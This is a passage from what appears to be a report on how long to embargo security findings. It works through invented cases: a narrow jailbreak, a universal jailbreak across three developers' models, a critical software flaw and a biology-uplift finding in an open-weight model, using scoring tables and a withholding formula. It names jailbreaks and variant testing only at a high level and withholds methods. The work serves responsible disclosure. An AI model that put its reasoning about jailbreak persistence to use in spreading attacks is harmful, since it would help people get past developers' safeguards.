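| Ease of weaponization | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Discoverability | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 7 | 11 | 13 |
| Level | Medium | High, raised to critical | Critical |

The examples assume that each axis of the CJS scale runs from 0 to 4, and that totals of 1–4, 5–8, 9–12 and 13–16 mean low, medium, high and critical. Anthropic's own bands may differ.

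The universal jailbreak scores 0 for discoverability because a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential, which leaves it one level below critical. Graders would have good reason to raise that level, since the method keeps working through long agentic tasks, which none of the four axes measures.

The biology scores loosely adapt a scale meant for hacking. Here capability gain measures how much the model helps people with basic training, compared with sources other than AI models. Eight of the 13 points come from the two axes that measure how soon attackers can use the finding, because anyone can download the model and ask it. This easy access raises the rating, but it also limits what secrecy can achieve.

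The software flaw gets a CVSS score instead. A flaw scores 9.8 out of 10 if an attacker can reach it over the network, without logging in or needing any action by the user, and gain full control of the program. That score combines 5.9 for impact and 3.9 for exploitability. If the tester had needed a jailbreak to find the flaw, the jailbreak would get its own rating and publication date.

### Inputs to the formula

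The formula divides the harm that a day of silence prevents by the harm it causes, and adds one half-life of silence each time that ratio doubles. For the biology finding, the table covers only the decision to name the model.

| Input (all assumed) | Narrow jailbreak | Universal jailbreak | Software flaw | Biology: model's name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from one successful attack | $5,000 | $200,000 | $500,000 | $100 million |
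| Attacks per day after publication, if everyone were exposed | 1 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.0002 |
| Share of those attacks that would happen anyway | 20% | 0% | 75% | 50% |
| Cost of a day of silence | $1,000 | $5,000 | $50,000 | $2,500 |
| Half-life | 1 day | 1 day | 30 days | 5 months |
| Ratio | 4 | 80 | 2 | 4 |
| Length after the fix | 2 days | 6 days | 30 days | 10 months, with no fix |

The third row stands for the share of attackers who already know. Of these figures, the 30-day half-life is the closest to a measurement. Qualys measured a half-life of about 16 days for flaws already under attack, and a quiet fix probably spreads more slowly.

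### The narrow jailbreak

Only the developer can fix this, and it can fix it for all users at once. In the best measured case of a fast repair, the US testing centre CAISI broke into OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent by combining ordinary software flaws with agent hijacking. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of the report. An unknown tester with a medium-severity jailbreak should expect to wait longer, so this example assumes that the new safeguard goes live on day 10.

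The formula then gives day 12. In the first message, the finder sets day 45 as the deadline for publishing a high-level account, following the proposed clock for medium-severity jailbreaks, and offers to publish two days after the fix. This offer fits policies like OpenAI's reasonably well, since OpenAI promises to work out a disclosure timeline with the finder once a sufficient mitigation is in place. Under the same policy, OpenAI generally won't reserve a CVE number for a flaw on its own servers, so without the finder's account the public catalogue would probably have no record of the jailbreak.

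The finder first checks that the prompt fails on other developers' models, then tells only the affected developer. The embargo ends early if somebody posts the technique.

The finder publishes the account on the last day. With a ratio of 4, the finder can also publish the method if fewer than one variant in four still works. Testing eleven variants and finding all of them blocked would give 95% confidence of that. The working attacks that the model wrote stay private.

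### The universal jailbreak

Three developers have to fix this separately, so each gets the full method and the same publication date on day 0. Anthropic's older statement *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* argued that developers need a process for telling each other about significant risks and ways to reduce them. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement now partly provides one, but the finder still writes to each developer directly. A government testing body gets the prompt on day 1, since it will want to run its own tests. If each of these four organisations has a 1% chance of leaking (assumed), the chance of at least one leak is about 4%.

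The deadline for the high-level account is day 21, with one 14-day extension for a developer that already has a working first mitigation. Suppose the three safeguards go live on days 2, 3 and 12. The six days from the formula start when the last safeguard goes live, so they end on day 18, before the deadline.

The method itself must pass a much harder test. At a ratio of 80, fewer than one variant in 80 may still work, and showing this takes about 240 blocked variants on each model, or 720 in all. Requiring that nothing gets through would keep the method secret forever. Resilient Cyber describes a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards institute NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt.

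The finder will probably never publish the method, in case it works on open-weight models. On the last day, the finder publishes the high-level account, naming any model still vulnerable to the jailbreak. The finder would publish it earlier if a stranger reported the same method, or if any developer's records showed signs that someone else was using it. If the prompt appears online, the finder publishes the account the same day.

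### The software flaw

The maintainers have to write a patch, and then thousands of administrators have to install it. *SoK* (2026), a "systematization of knowledge" or survey of research, reports that the median time to fix an outside report for Google's Chrome browser was 50 days from 2020 to 2023 and 36 to 45 days in 2026. For reports that named an AI system as the finder, the median was 16 to 26 days. Those reports may have been more severe or better documented, so AI may not be the reason for the difference. Chrome has paid staff, and a volunteer project will often be slower. The example assumes a patch on day 25.

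The finder sends the maintainers a report with a proposed patch and sets a 30-day deadline for the fix, with one 14-day extension if they can show progress. If nobody replies within 15 days, the finder passes the report to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, a step that Anthropic also plans for its own reports. Because the flaw is critical, CERT/CC or a national response team hears about it within a day or two even if the maintainers reply. Linux distributors learn about it through Openwall's private list about a week before the patch comes out.

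The 75% figure for attacks that would happen anyway is the weakest input. It covers the period after the patch, when attackers can read the fix, and nobody has measured it. Rediscovery experiments give some idea of how much flaws differ in how easily they are found again. *HoF-Bench* (2026) gave several AI models the source files containing real flaws that AI had found earlier. With extra context, every model found 21 of the flaws and no model found 11 others. Repeated scans found more flaws, and scans spread across different models found still more.

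*Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) reports a smaller test with lower numbers. GPT-5.5 found two of six flaws linked to Anthropic's Mythos, Claude Opus 4.7 found one, and Kimi K2 found none. Both experiments gave the models the right files, which an outsider would first have to find in a large program. Whoever found the software flaw can run a similar test with several models and repeated scans. If most of them find the flaw, the share who already know is probably high even before the patch.

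The formula gives 30 days after the day 25 patch, so the finder publishes the technical details on day 55. Anthropic's policy for 2027 gives the same date. Project Zero's current rule would give day 90, and its rule for 2028 would give day 30, five days after the patch. The finder names the product in the first week, publishes the severity and a request to install the patch on day 25, and leaves working attack code out of the day 55 report.

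If attacks begin before the patch, the deadline falls to seven days, and a company that sells the program in the EU must tell the authorities within 24 hours. Attacks can also shorten the half-life. CrowdSec's *How to Prioritise CVEs by Real Exploitation, Beyond CVSS* (2026) notes that US federal agencies must fix publicly exposed flaws in the highest-risk group within 72 hours once attackers are exploiting them. If every administrator moved that fast, a few days of silence after the patch would be enough.

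### The biology finding

Nobody can recall the model, but its developer can train the next version differently, hosting companies can filter requests, and DNA suppliers can check that their screening would catch an order for the pathogen. The finder can separately release or withhold a general warning, the name of the model, and the trial's prompts and answers.

A warning that some open-weight models now give this kind of help might add $1,000 a day in harm and $10,000 a day in benefit (both assumed), so the formula gives no embargo. The finder still waits 30 days (assumed) so that a second team can repeat part of the trial, because the result could be wrong and suppliers and legislators may spend money because of it.

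Naming the model is riskier here than naming a product with an ordinary software flaw, because the name tells an attacker which file to download. The extra harm from naming it should fade as newer open-weight models match it and other groups publish their own tests. If that harm halves every five months, the name stays private for ten months. The government, the developer and the hosting companies need the name immediately because they can act on it privately.

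The prompts and answers stay private permanently. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) is a useful model for what can still be published. It compares eight open-weight systems across eleven hazard categories and publishes the methods and results. It withholds operational details that could materially help attackers, but allows controlled independent review. A biology team could do the same, and a custodian such as IBBIS could hold the trial data if it agrees.

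The deadline rule therefore sets a fixed date for publishing the warning and a review every three months of whether to name the model. A public test that names the same model, or evidence that somebody has already used it to plan an attack, would justify releasing the name without further delay, but not the prompts.

### Which input matters most

The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their starting values. Each one-level increase in severity is assumed to quadruple the harm.

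| Finding | Starting length | Half-life doubled | One severity level higher | 90% of attackers already know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow jailbreak | 2 days | 4 days | 4 days | 0 days |
| Universal jailbreak | 6 days | 13 days | 8 days | 3 days |
| Software flaw | 30 days | 60 days | 90 days | 0 days |
| Biology: model's name | 10 months | 20 months | 20 months | 0 months |

The share of attackers who already know has the largest effect of any input, because it can remove the reason for an embargo. That happens at 80% for the narrow jailbreak, at about 88% for the software flaw and the model's name, and only at about 99% for the universal jailbreak. This share also has the least evidence behind it. For the software flaw, lowering the estimate from 75% to 50% would double the wait to 60 days.

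The half-life matters most when comparing findings of different kinds. If the universal jailbreak were a flaw in software that users patch with a 30-day half-life, its withholding period would rise from six days to about 190. If the software flaw could be fixed as quickly as a hosted model, its withholding period would fall from 30 days to one. Measured half-lives vary widely even within ordinary software. Qualys's figure for F5 and Cisco network equipment is about 230 days, which would keep the software flaw's details private for 230 days after the patch.

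The effect of severity depends on the harm from silence staying the same. That is plausible for the universal jailbreak, since the public can do little about it. For the software flaw, the harm from silence probably rises with severity, because administrators who know about the flaw can switch off the vulnerable server program. If that harm also rose fourfold, the embargo would stay at 30 days.

For both jailbreaks, all but one of the lengths in the table are shorter than the 10 or 12 days assumed for the repair, and the exception is only a day longer. A finder with a jailbreak of a hosted model can therefore spend less effort on the formula and more on getting the developer to start work.

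### Severity against ability to fix

This table is a worked example, not a standard. The four invented findings fill four of its cells. The other two cells apply Anthropic's 45-day tier for less severe software flaws and the proposal for jailbreaks that work only on open-weight models, both described earlier.

| Severity | The developer can fix it for everyone | The vendor writes a patch and users install it | Nobody can fix it |
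|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Narrow jailbreak: account 2 days after the fix, or on day 45 at the latest | Fix due by day 45, details about 30 days after the patch | Jailbreak of an open-weight model: method soon after a report to the developer, harmful answers never |
| High or critical | Universal jailbreak: account on day 21, method only if fewer than one variant in 80 works on any of the models | Software flaw: fix due by day 30, details 30 days after the patch (day 55 here) | Biology finding: warning on day 30, model's name after about 10 months, prompts and answers never |

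Raising severity from medium to critical brings the deadline forward in the first two columns but delays publication in the last, where there is no repair to speed up.

### Signs that the length was wrong

Repeated extensions usually mean that the finder misjudged how long the repair would take, or that the vendor doesn't expect the finder to enforce the deadline. In June 2026 VulnCheck pointed out that ten of Anthropic's findings had passed its 90-day deadline unpublished, and 168 more would reach it within 30 days. One extension for a stated reason is normal. If the vendor asks for a second for the same reason, the finder should find out how many other reports are waiting and either agree on an order for handling them or publish a limited advisory.

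Rediscovery during an embargo suggests that the embargo is too long. A Linux kernel maintainer who signs as greg k-h (2026) says different groups report the same kernel flaw within the few days it takes to merge a fix, so a 30-day embargo there would be far too long. The cause of an early disclosure isn't always clear, though. iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure* attributes the early disclosure of Dirty Frag, a flaw that gives an ordinary user full control of most Linux systems, to parallel discovery. By another account, the embargo ended early in May 2026 because somebody noticed the fix in the public code and worked out what it was for. Parallel discovery is a reason to shorten the next embargo, but if an outsider read the fix, it would be better to prepare the fix in private or publish the finding as soon as the fix appears.

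The formula predicts some attacks soon after publication even when the embargo is the right length, so an early attack doesn't prove that the finder published too early. The finder publishes the software flaw's details while half the systems are still exposed, and the inputs imply two or three attacks in the following week. Ten attacks would mean that the assumed attack rate was too low and that the next embargo for a similar flaw should be longer. If the attacks began before publication, more attackers already knew about the flaw than the finder assumed, and the embargo should have been shorter. *SoK* finds that the time from disclosure to attack has not shortened noticeably, so a sudden run of fast attacks on one flaw probably reflects something about that flaw.

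When a company finishes a fix long before the deadline, the deadline did nothing to hurry it. If the finder of the narrow jailbreak had waited until day 45 to publish, the public would have gone without the account for 33 days longer than the formula recommends. The finder can easily avoid this by tying publication to the fix and keeping the deadline only as a limit. The finder can also set an earlier deadline for the next report to the same company. Before doing either, the finder should test the fix against a few variants of the jailbreak, because a company can finish very quickly by blocking only the example in the report.
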